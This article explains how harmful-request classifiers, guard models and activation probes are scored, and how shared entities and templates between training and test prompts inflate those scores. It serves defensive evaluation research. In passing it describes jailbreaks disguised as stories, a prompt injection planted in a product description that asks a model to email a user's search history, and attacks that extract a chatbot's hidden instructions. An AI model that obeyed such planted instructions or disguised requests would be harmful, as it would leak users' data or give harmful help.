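# Harmful-request classifiers on unseen prompts, compared with rule-based filters

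## What are harmful-request classifiers and rule-based filters, and how are they scored?

A harmful request is a prompt that asks a language model for help that would enable or carry out harm. Companies that run these models usually screen prompts with separate software that blocks or allows each one. Some of these screens are rule-based filters, which use fixed keywords, lists or patterns written by a person. Others are learned classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Many companies also screen the model's replies, since a prompt that looks innocent can lead to a harmful answer.

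Developers of learned classifiers often report near-perfect scores. Most of those scores are inflated because the test prompts resemble the training prompts. It is still unclear how well the same classifiers do on prompts unlike their training prompts, and whether a list of keywords would do about as well on those prompts.

### One request through six detectors

The prompt "How do I pick my neighbour's lock without her noticing?" is relatively mild, but most annotators would label it harmful because it asks for help with a break-in.

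A rule-based filter compares the characters of a prompt with its patterns and outputs a match or no match. One pattern might match whenever "lock" comes within three words after "pick". The filter isn't trained on data, so it covers only what its author thought of. This pattern flags "Is it legal to pick a lock?" but lets through "How do I open my neighbour's door without a key?"

A word-count classifier reduces the prompt to a tally of its words, sometimes with short phrases added, and throws away the rest of the word order. Naive Bayes, the simplest of the family, learns from labelled prompts how much more often each word turns up in the harmful ones, and multiplies the ratios:

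$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}\prod_{w \in x}\frac{P(w\mid \text{harmful})}{P(w\mid \text{harmless})}$$

Suppose "lock" is five times as common in the harmful training prompts as in the harmless ones, "noticing" is four times as common, and the other words are equally common in both. Even starting odds then become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95% that the prompt is harmful. The other common method, TF-IDF with logistic regression, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts and fits the coefficients for all the words together, one per word. Both methods produce a score between 0 and 1. If they count only single words, both give "How do I lock my neighbour's pick" the same score as "How do I pick my neighbour's lock".

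A fine-tuned text encoder is a neural network trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on labelled prompts. It represents each word by a vector that depends on all the words before and after it, so "pick" has a different vector in "pick a lock" than in "pick a colour". A small final layer turns the vectors into scores. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that takes in the names of the possible labels along with the prompt. In a single pass, it scores the prompt as safe or unsafe and rates it against 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies.

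Guard models do the same job by generating text. They are language models, mostly with several billion parameters, that a developer has fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. For the lock request, the NVIDIA guard that Mozilla.ai documents in *Nemotron Content Safety* should write "Prompt harm: harmful", after some reasoning if the operator asks for it. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard* has a third verdict, "Controversial", between safe and unsafe. Generating text is slower than using an encoder. On short inputs, Zaratiana and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds for their encoder and 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Some guards also give no usable score. According to Mozilla.ai's page on *gpt oss safeguard*, an OpenAI guard that applies whatever policy the operator supplies, the model returns a verdict without a calibrated probability, so the operator has no score threshold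 to adjust.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt, rather than on the text itself. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran prompts through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, took the final layer's vector $h$ at the last token of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression. The score is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled prompts sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. Whoever runs the probe needs access to the model's internals, or else a smaller open model running alongside it.

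The last option is to skip the specialised training and ask a general language model to act as judge. The model receives the prompt and an instruction written by the operator, and returns a verdict in words. The operator supplies no labelled prompts, although the model learned a good deal about harm in its own training. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares models with and without specialised training on an internal test of labelling content under several policies. The 120-billion-parameter guard scored 46.3%, and the general model of the same size and family scored 32.5%. But GPT-5 with reasoning, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, scored 43.2% with no guard training of that kind.

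### Three tasks that studies often mix

The lock prompt is a direct harmful request, meaning that its harm is obvious. A jailbreak disguises such a request so that a model won't refuse it, for example as a story in which a retired burglar teaches his nephew burglary step by step.

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that a model reads on someone else's behalf, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. In one example from Fomin's collection, a laptop's product description contains a polite request to fetch the user's Google search history and email it to a given address. The user could have typed the same request innocently, but here it is an attack because it was planted in the product description.

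Studies often pool all of this as "malicious" against "benign". Fomin does so too, with 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts, but also reports the share of prompts that each detector flagged, task by task:

| Prompts flagged (%) | Prompt Guard 2 (text encoder) | Llama Guard (guard model) | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
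| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 71.2 |
| Injections planted in data | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 66.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Llama Guard catches nearly all the direct requests and about a quarter of the injections, which is unsurprising because Meta trained it to catch direct requests. ProtectAI's dedicated injection detector flagged none of the harmful requests and only 8% of the planted injections. The judge's 7.1% is partly due to the wording of its instruction. When Fomin tried four other versions, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, and the version that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts.

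Each of these figures applies only to the task it was measured on. Much of the best evidence on unseen prompts comes from injection detectors, so it bears on harmful requests only by analogy.

### From counts to metrics

A detector that outputs a score needs a threshold, the value at or above which it flags a prompt. Imagine 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and a detector with its threshold at 0.5:

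| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. (Some authors report specificity instead, which is the other 95%.) Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

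$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71.$$

Plain accuracy, the share of all prompts the detector gets right, is 93.5% here, but letting every prompt through would score 90%.

Unlike recall and the false alarm rate, precision and F1 depend on the share of test prompts that are harmful. If the same detector screens 10,000 prompts, including the same 100 harmful ones, it still catches 80 but now raises 495 false alarms, so precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. The share of harmful prompts in real traffic is probably closer to this 1% than the share in most benchmarks is.

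A detector can also have a decent F1 while flagging far too many harmless inputs. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai reports an F1 of 0.78 for Deepset's injection detector on a test of emails with planted instructions. The detector caught every attack (recall 1.0), but more than a third of its alarms were false (precision 0.64). Fomin tested a Deepset detector on a wider collection, where it caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

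AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC measures only the ranking. For example, suppose all 900 harmless prompts score below 0.2, while 90 of the harmful ones score between 0.3 and 0.45 and the other ten score above 0.5. The AUC is exactly 1 because every harmful prompt outranks every harmless one, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses 90% of the harmful prompts.

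Moving the threshold to 0.25 would fix that example completely, but the operator would need labelled harmful prompts of the new kind to know this, and has none when the prompts are truly unseen. Fomin's probe shows the problem with real data. Fomin trained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. The AUC was 0.912 over all the left-out datasets pooled together, but at threshold 0.5 the probe flagged 42.8% of the 400 harmful requests in one of them, HarmBench. HarmBench has no AUC of its own because it has no harmless prompts in Fomin's collection. The best threshold also varied widely between left-out datasets, so no single threshold would have solved the problem.

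### The datasets that recur

Nearly every study uses the same few public collections. AdvBench is a list of 520 short, blunt harmful requests, such as one for ways to obtain and use firearms illegally. HarmBench is a later, more varied set of harmful requests, built to compare methods of attacking language models. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on matching topics.

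XSTest consists of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The safe prompts are the standard test of whether a detector flags harmless requests because of their vocabulary. WildGuardTest, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 1,700 items labelled harmful or harmless, some synthetic and some written by people.

The harmless examples in a training set often come from datasets unrelated to safety. Alpaca is a set of 52,000 everyday instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. Dolly is a similar set of 15,000 that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand.

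### What current guard models score

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on June 11, 2026, compares current guards. The firm partnered with NVIDIA and included several NVIDIA guards, though it describes the analysis as independent. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, all 450 from XSTest, and 5,083 from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, of which roughly 7% are toxic. The main score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so XSTest counts as much as ToxicChat, which is eleven times its size. The comparison also includes charts of recall against specificity, which are probably more useful to an operator.

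Zaratiana and colleagues tabulate the same kind of figure for their own encoder and six guards, among them three from the Artificial Analysis field (Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard). These are F1 scores for labelling prompts, in percent:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 88.1 | 98.7 | 89.4 |
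| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 88.9 | 98.9 | 88.0 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.5 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 84.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 73.0 | 97.2 | 82.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 69.6 |

Size helps little, as the largest model ranks last. The HarmBench scores are somewhat inflated for every model because the test contains only harmful prompts. It can't measure false alarms, so a program that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score. Scores are lower on a broader pool. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples from four datasets, including HarmBench, and the best recall was 83.97%, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard.

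Models with similar F1 scores can have very different false-alarm rates. Mozilla.ai measured an F1 of 88.8 for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard on WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest, which is close to WildGuard's 88.9 in the table. On the safe prompts of XSTest, the Nemotron guard raised false alarms 26% of the time, compared with 1.2% for WildGuard on Mozilla.ai's *wild guard* page. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so these rates mean the Nemotron guard blocked 65 harmless questions and WildGuard blocked 3.

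Strictly, the two F1 scores should not be compared, because they come from different test software. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if the dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software are all the same. It also attaches a warning to any score on a dataset that the guard was trained on, such as the Nemotron guard's 0.853 on Aegis, NVIDIA's own dataset. GLiGuard's 87.5 on WildGuardTest is a related case, because Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on WildGuardTrain, the companion set from the same makers. The warning is either present or absent, so it doesn't show how much the shared source raised the score.

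## How does overlap between training and test prompts raise a classifier's score?

GLiGuard's training and test prompts came from the same makers. Training and test prompts can also share templates or entities. A template is a prompt's sentence frame, such as "How do I make X?" An entity is the specific substance, person, organisation or tool that fills the frame. A classifier can memorise what the two sets share and reuse it in the test, so a high score is weak evidence of how well it handles prompts without those shared features.

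### What a classifier can memorise

When training and test prompts mention the same entities, a classifier can raise its score by memorising one label per name. If all the training prompts that mention thermite are harmful and all those that mention sourdough are harmless, it can correctly label test prompts that follow the same pattern while ignoring what the user wants to do. Memorised labels don't help with substances absent from the training prompts, and they lead the classifier to mark a chemistry student's question about why thermite burns so hot as harmful.

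When training and test prompts share templates, a classifier can raise its score by memorising one verdict per template. People who write prompts in bulk tend to reuse a few templates, and those for harmful prompts may differ from those for harmless ones. Jailbreaks are an extreme case because one method can disguise almost any request. The data in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) combine 12 known jailbreak methods with 808 harmful requests into 9,696 prompts. A classifier could flag all of them just by recognising the 12 methods, and would presumably also flag a harmless request disguised the same way. Prompt-injection detectors can make a similar mistake by recognising the task that the attacked system is working on, so *DriftNet* (2026) uses a split in which no task template occurs in both training and test data.

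Overlap from a shared source is harder to identify, because prompts from the same dataset share unintended features such as typical length, punctuation, politeness, and the patterns of whichever model generated the text. If the harmful prompts all come from AdvBench and the harmless ones all come from Alpaca, a classifier only has to tell the two datasets apart. Fomin's procedure of leaving out a whole dataset at a time removes most of this overlap, but datasets with different names can still contain the same prompts. StrongREJECT, another popular set of harmful requests, includes some AdvBench prompts, so *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* removed the duplicates before using both.

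Contamination checks often look only for copies of test prompts in the training data. *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, reports that one training set in its comparison overlaps with the attack benchmarks "in topic but not in exact prompt". A model can't have memorised the benchmark prompts from that set, but it could still have memorised entities and phrasings that appear in them.

### Forty templates and fifty entities

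Suppose a researcher fills 40 templates with 50 entities each. Half the entities are explosives and poisons, and the rest are things like bread and candles. Every template is a variation on "How do I make X at home?", so the entity alone determines the label. This gives 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The researcher shuffles them, trains on 1,600 and tests on 400.

Each entity occurs in 40 prompts, about 32 of which are in the training data. An entity would be missing from training only if all 40 were in the test set, which has a probability of at most about $0.2^{40}$, or $10^{-28}$. The probability is even smaller for a template, which occurs in 50 prompts. So practically every test prompt has both its entity and its template in the training data. The exact combination is new each time, so a search for exact duplicates finds nothing.

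A lookup table that stores one label per entity and ignores the rest of the prompt would score 100% on entities in the table. On any other entity it could only guess, so it would score 50%.

Holding out templates would not expose this. The researcher could train on 32 templates, test on the other 8, and truthfully report perfect accuracy on unseen phrasings, but all 50 entities would still appear in both sets. Only a split by entity, say 40 for training and 10 for testing, brings the score down to 50%.

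Shared templates can also raise the score. If half the templates are like "How do I poison someone with X?" and the other half are like "Who invented X?", the template determines the label, so a lookup table of templates would pass any test that changes only the entities and reuses the templates.

| Split | Entity table, where entities settle the label | Template table, where templates settle the label |
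|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 100% |
| No template on both sides | 100% | 50% |
| No entity on both sides | 50% | 100% |
| Neither on both sides | 50% | 50% |

Nobody knows in advance which of the two a real classifier has memorised, so a careful test holds out both. Some researchers also keep close rewrites of a prompt on the same side of the training/test split as the original, as in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026).

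Overlap would have been just as bad in the jailbreak data above if its makers had applied the 12 methods to all 808 requests first and then split the resulting 9,696 prompts at random into halves. A test prompt would have had a new request only if the other 11 prompts made from that request had also landed in the test half, which would be true of about 2 of the 4,848 test prompts. Instead, they split the requests into halves before applying the methods.

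An ordinarily trained neural network can turn into something like a lookup table. The best-known case has nothing to do with safety. Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase*, examined a benchmark on which models had to break a long sentence into several short ones. Their plain network scored 77.5 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the output matches reference answers. Almost none of the long sentences appeared in both the training and test sets, but about 90% of the distinct short sentences in the test answers also occurred in the training answers. About 97% of the network's output sentences occurred word for word in the training data. The network had memorised facts about entities. When Aharoni and Goldberg gave it only the name "Alan Shepard", repeated three times, it produced sentences saying that Alan Shepard was dead and had been a test pilot.

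Aharoni and Goldberg then divided the data again so that each fact appeared in either the training set or the test set, but not both. The network's score fell from 77.5 to 5.3, far below the 55.7 scored by copying out the long sentence unchanged. A version with a mechanism for copying words from the input did better, but its score still fell from 87.5 to 25.0.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, ran all four rows of the table above on a task much closer to harmful requests. Their detectors look for prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The data combine 212 sets of instructions with harmless questions and with attacks built from 83 templates, and Zhang and colleagues held out 30% of the instructions and 30% of the templates. One detector is a small network that reads the probabilities a language model assigns to the last 20 tokens (words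 or word pieces) of the input. The other appends the sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" and reads the probabilities of that sentence instead. These are the AUCs, averaged over 11 language models:

| Test prompts | Last 20 tokens | Appended sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Seen instructions, seen templates | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| New instructions, seen templates | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| Seen instructions, new templates | 0.764 | 0.973 |
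| Both new | 0.753 | 0.966 |

The hidden instructions don't help predict the label here, because the same instructions occur with both attacks and harmless questions. Holding them out therefore barely lowers the score. New templates lowered the first detector's score by about 21 points. When both the instructions and the template were new, its AUC for Llama 4 Scout, one of the 11 models, was 0.545, barely better than guessing. If only the instructions had been held out, the reported figure for "unseen" data would have been 0.971.

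The second detector lost less than 2 points on the same prompts. Overlap lets a classifier memorise, but how much this raises its score depends on its input. The last 20 tokens of an attack are mostly the wording of its template. The probability of the appended sentence likely depends more on the request inside the template, which old and new templates have in common.

### How large the inflation is

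Let $q$ be the share of test prompts that overlap with the training data. The reported accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{reported}} = q\,A_{\text{seen}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{unseen}}$$

Subtracting the accuracy on unseen prompts gives the inflation:

$$A_{\text{reported}} - A_{\text{unseen}} = q\,(A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{unseen}})$$

A classifier that gets 99% right on prompts with familiar entities and 75% on the rest will score 79.8% if a fifth of the test prompts overlap, which is 4.8 points too high. If half overlap, it will score 87%, and if 95% overlap, it will score 97.8%, which is nearly 23 points too high. The lookup table above is the worst case with balanced labels. Its $q$ is almost 1 and its two accuracies are 100% and 50%, so its score is inflated by almost 50 points.

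The formula is exact for accuracy, and for recall if $q$ is the overlapping share of the harmful prompts. It is only approximate for AUC, because AUC compares pairs of prompts, and one prompt in a pair may overlap while the other doesn't.

If the classifier does equally well on both parts, its score is not inflated, even when $q$ is large. The difference can also be negative. Suppose the training data contain "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?", labelled harmful, and the test set contains "How do I pick my own lock?", labelled harmless. A classifier that relies on resemblance will wrongly label the second prompt harmful because of the overlap.

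*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) measures this overlap for a model that checks translations of written problems into formal code. Of the 950 test rows, 298 (31.4%) had exactly the same problem text as a training row, and in 44 of those the translation was identical too. Measured by problem identifier, $q$ was zero, because the repeated problems had new identifiers. The detection score was 0.982 on the rows with familiar text, 0.955 on the others and 0.961 overall, so the overlap added 0.006. The formula gives about 0.008, which is close for a score that may not be a plain average over rows.

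That inflation is tiny, mainly because the model did nearly as well on new problems. It was measurable because 652 test rows had no overlap. With a random split of the 2,000 prompts in the example, removing the overlapping ones would leave an empty test set, so the researcher would have to divide the prompts differently and train the classifier again.

### Shared people and shared rules

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did retrain their detectors, so they measured the effect of shared entities directly. The detectors predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly. The questions are about scientists, and often several are about the same scientist, so a random split puts questions about the same people in both the training and test sets.

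One detector removes influential words from the question and records how the model's preference between two answers changes, along with some of the model's internal activations. The other is a small network that reads only a middle layer of activations. These are the AUCs with Llama-3.1-8B as the model that answers:

| Detector and questions | People kept apart | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Word removal, facts the model knows | 0.908 | 0.917 |
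| Activations only, facts the model knows | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Word removal, all questions | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Activations only, all questions | 0.626 | 0.808 |

Having the same people in the training and test prompts raised the first detector's score by 1 to 3 points and the second's by 14 to 18. On facts the model has learned, the two detectors score almost the same with a random split but differ by 14 points when the training and test prompts cover different people. Overlap can therefore hide a large difference between methods as well as raise their scores.

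Tong and colleagues point out that a network that reads a model's activations can learn patterns specific to particular people. The activations for a question about Marie Curie carry information about her, so the network can learn that the model tends to get questions about her wrong. Fomin's probe for harmful requests also reads activations, so entities that appear in both training and test prompts could inflate its score in the same way.

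The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. The scores with no person in both the training and test sets come from five-fold cross-validation, while the others come from repeated single splits, so part of the difference may be due to the procedure. The text also gives 0.730 where the table has 0.765, which would make the gap 17 points instead of 14. Either gap is far larger than the first detector's gain.

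*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), an audit of detectors for rule violations, found that overlap did not inflate scores overall. Each case pairs a written rule, for example from data protection law, with a scenario that breaks or obeys it. In 68% of the test cases, the source rule also occurred in the training data. The detector's AUC was 0.956 on all test cases and 0.962 on those with new rules. In 13 of the 19 legal and policy domains where the comparison was possible, the AUC on new rules was at least as high as the AUC on all cases.

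The exception was a domain on fundamental rights, where the AUC fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 of its 200 test cases had new rules, and 18 of those cases were violations. With so few cases, an AUC of 0.731 has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the fall is about two standard errors. A fall of that size in one of 19 domains is not very surprising.

The large overlap probably had little effect because the rules gave the detector almost nothing to memorise. When Sadhu and colleagues showed it the rule without the scenario, its AUC was 0.563, close to guessing. When they deleted the rule and kept the scenario, the AUC stayed at about 0.95. The detector was also very simple, a single direction computed from the difference between two averages, which leaves little room for storing individual rules. In the formula, $q$ was 0.68 but the difference it multiplies was about zero.

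This makes the audit a poor guide to harmful requests, where the entity is often a strong clue to the label. A prompt that mentions a nerve agent is much more likely to be harmful than one that mentions a vegetable.

### Overlap in harmful-request data

No published study appears to measure how much shared entities raise the scores of harmful-request classifiers, so the effect has to be inferred from related tasks. In the study by Tong and colleagues, shared entities raised scores by about 1 to 18 points, depending on the detector.

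Some developers of safety classifiers avoid the problem without measuring it. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained text encoders to recognise harmful replies. They sent each prompt to 16 language models, using several attack techniques and settings, so each of their 5,406 main prompts produced about 99 rows of data. Splitting the rows at random would have put nearly every prompt in both the training and test sets, which would have let the classifier raise its score by memorising which prompts tend to draw harmful replies. Jeon and colleagues therefore kept all the rows for a prompt in the same set. They didn't train a second classifier on a random split, so it is unknown how much the overlap would have raised the score.

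Other developers accept some overlap on purpose. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 51,000 items in 13 language settings, based on 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. Language models extracted rules from these documents and then wrote requests that break each rule. Each of the simplest requests, called seed queries, is paired with a harmless version that differs as little as possible. Refined queries hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language. The training set of 31,000 items and the test set of 20,000 share the same rules and construction templates. These templates are the instructions for the model that wrote the requests, so sharing them is closer to sharing a source than to sharing a sentence frame.

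Zhao and colleagues defend the design by comparing their rules to the harm categories that other benchmarks share between training and test data. They also generated the training and test sets in separate runs instead of dividing one pool. They found no exact duplicates between the sets, even ignoring capitalization and spacing. For each test query, they then used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that can be compared for meaning, to find the most similar training query under the same rule. Only 14 pairs reached a similarity of 0.70, and the researchers found no near-duplicates when they read them.

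The first argument is reasonable for an operator who wants to enforce exactly these rules, since the requests that matter in use will also concern those rules. It is a weaker justification for the shared construction templates, because real users don't write like the model that generated the data. The search for duplicates makes it unlikely that many test queries repeat the request and scenario of a training query, but a guard could still have memorised the rules or the writing patterns of the model that wrote both sets.

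The same paper contains the nearest thing to a direct measurement for screening requests. Zhao and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter guard, BabelGuard, in two stages and withheld a random 10% of the rules from the first. They tested it on requests about the withheld rules after the first stage, and again after the second stage had added those rules. Both times, the guard received the text of the relevant rule along with the request. The last row gives the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also received the rules but had no training on BabelSafe:

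| Guard and rules tested | F1, seed queries | F1, refined queries |
|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard, withheld rules, before training on them | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| BabelGuard, same rules, after training on them | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters), all rules | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Training on the rules raised F1 by 14 points on seed queries and 8 on refined ones. The withheld rules were probably no harder than the rest, because after the second stage the guard scored the same on them as on the other 90%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself, whatever its content. But even the requests about withheld rules came from the same process that generated the training data, so the lower figures may still be too high for requests from real users.

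On the full test set, BabelGuard leads gpt-oss-safeguard by 12 points on seed queries and 6 on refined ones. On rules it had not trained on, BabelGuard scores slightly lower than gpt-oss-safeguard does on all rules. This comparison is approximate because the two scores cover different sets of rules, but most of BabelGuard's lead on this benchmark seems to come from having trained on the rules in the test.

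## How is a test set built that shares no entities or templates with the training data?

Withholding rules from BabelGuard was easy because each request came labeled with the rule it breaks. Most prompt collections have no such labels. A disjoint split keeps the training prompts' entities, templates or both out of the test prompts, and to build one from these collections, a researcher has to find the overlap in the text.

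### Linking prompts into groups

One procedure for this has four steps:

1. List the entities in each prompt and write all names for the same thing in one form, so that "TNT", "tnt" and "trinitrotoluene" count as one entity.
2. Replace each entity with a slot that names its type. "How do I make thermite at home?" becomes "How do I make SUBSTANCE at home?", which is the template.
3. Link any two prompts that have an entity or a template in common.
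4. Treat all prompts connected by a chain of links as one group, and assign each group whole to training or test.

Take these six prompts:

- How do I make thermite at home?
- How do I make sourdough at home?
- Why does thermite burn so hot?
- Why does magnesium burn so hot?
- Who invented dynamite?
- Who invented gunpowder?

The first four prompts form one group, and the last two form another. The sourdough and magnesium prompts share no entity or template, but they still have to go on the same side of the split. If the researcher separated them, an entity or a template would end up on both sides wherever the two thermite prompts went.

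Missing a link in the first step is usually worse than adding a false one. If the researcher doesn't notice that two names refer to the same explosive, prompts about it can end up in both the training and test sets without anyone noticing. A false link only merges two groups, which leaves fewer ways to split the data. But a very common entity, such as "my phone", can link most of a dataset, so the researcher has to decide which entities are specific enough to matter.

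Language models can do much of the extraction. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used templates to translate harmful prompts, because models often refuse to translate such prompts intact but will translate them with the harmful words removed. One model replaced those words with typed slots and translated the result, and a second model checked the templates. Of 110,000 templates in 44 languages, 109,425 passed. For a disjoint split, the model would also have to extract the harmless entities, which this pipeline leaves in place.

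### When every template meets every entity

Linking prompts that share a template or an entity cannot split the 2,000 prompts made from 40 templates and 50 entities. Any two of them are at most two links apart, because some third prompt combines the template of one with the entity of the other. All 2,000 prompts therefore form a single group, which leaves nothing to test on. Even a random 200 of them would form a single group about 98% of the time.

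The remedy is to split the list of templates and the list of entities separately, here 80/20, and let the prompts fall where they may:

| | 40 training entities | 10 test entities |
|---|---|---|
| 32 training templates | 1,280 prompts, for training | 320 prompts, only the entity is new |
| 8 test templates | 320 prompts, only the template is new | 80 prompts, both are new |

The classifier trains on the 1,280 prompts and none of the other 720. The researcher should report the score on the 80 prompts as the result for unseen data. The two sets of 320 show whether a classifier has memorised entities or templates. Since the entity determines the label in this example, the researcher should draw five test entities from the harmful ones and five from the harmless ones. Otherwise the test set could contain very few harmful prompts.

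The price is a small test set. If a classifier gets 72 of the 80 prompts right, its accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{80}} \approx 0.034.$$

The 95% interval is roughly 81% to 95%. Recall is even less certain because only 40 of the prompts are harmful. If the classifier catches 36 of them, the interval for recall is about 77% to 96%.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 80 prompts as independent. The prompts contain only ten entities, and a classifier that doesn't recognise one of them may get all eight of its prompts wrong. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results on two prompts with the same entity, the 80 prompts are worth only

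$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{80}{1 + (8-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$ that is about 18, and the margin of error grows to around 14 points either way. Shared templates add to the problem. A bootstrap (recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data) should therefore resample whole entities and templates instead of single prompts.

A researcher can test on all 2,000 prompts by rotating the split. Five groups of templates and five of entities give 25 combinations, each with its own 80 test prompts. After 25 rounds of training, each prompt has been tested once with both its template and its entity absent from the training data, and the result depends on 50 entities instead of ten.

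Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used this kind of rotation to study refusals by language models. They appended 24 harm words, each matched with a neutral word ("bomb" with "garden"), to 96 prompts and looked for a common direction in which the harm words shift a model's activations. They divided the prompts and the words into four parts each, which gave 16 blocks, and computed the direction for each block using only prompts and words that did not appear in it. In 95% of the unseen combinations, the harm word shifted the activations the predicted way. The same design would work for a harmful-request classifier, though the experiment did not include one.

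### The prompt-leakage study as a worked example

*The Model's Tell*, a study of attacks that extract hidden instructions, is the best worked example among the detection studies. Zhang and colleagues held out 30% of the instructions and 30% of the attack templates. They also set aside a fifth of the prompts that used neither a held-out instruction nor a held-out template, which gives the ordinary test score that most papers report. This left 12,787 prompts for training and four test sets: 3,197 prompts with no new instructions or templates, 6,912 with new instructions, 7,104 with new templates and 3,072 with both.

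The 1,600 attacks in the 3,072-prompt test set use only about 25 templates, roughly 64 prompts each, so the sample size for measuring how a detector handles new attack wording is closer to 25. For this purpose, the set's advantage over one of 80 prompts is smaller than the totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues retrained each detector with five random seeds and averaged the scores, which reduces the noise from training but not from the choice of templates.

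They also ran a version in which the attacker wants documents that the model has retrieved from a private collection. Here they made the held-out content more different. The training documents came from Wikipedia and a financial dataset, and the new ones from company emails, medical texts and scientific claims. These are the AUCs of the same two detectors, again averaged over the 11 language models:

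| Test prompts | Number | Last 20 tokens | Appended sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3,114 | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| New documents | 7,152 | 0.951 | 0.988 |
| New attack templates | 15,596 | 0.864 | 0.986 |
| Both new | 7,200 | 0.824 | 0.987 |

The first detector scored 2 points lower with new documents, 11 lower with new templates, and 15 lower with both. In the original version, where the new instructions came from the same collection as the old ones, they had lowered its score by almost nothing. The second detector's score is nearly the same in every row.

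As a further check, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained. The AUC dropped to about 0.5, which they take as evidence that the detectors don't memorise individual samples. This is weak evidence about templates, because shuffling leaves no template with a consistent label to memorise. A better control would give all the prompts from one template the same random label. A detector that memorises templates would then still do well on templates it saw in training.

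### Matching on shared text

Most researchers don't extract entities at all. They compare the wording of prompts, which is cheaper and catches a different kind of overlap.

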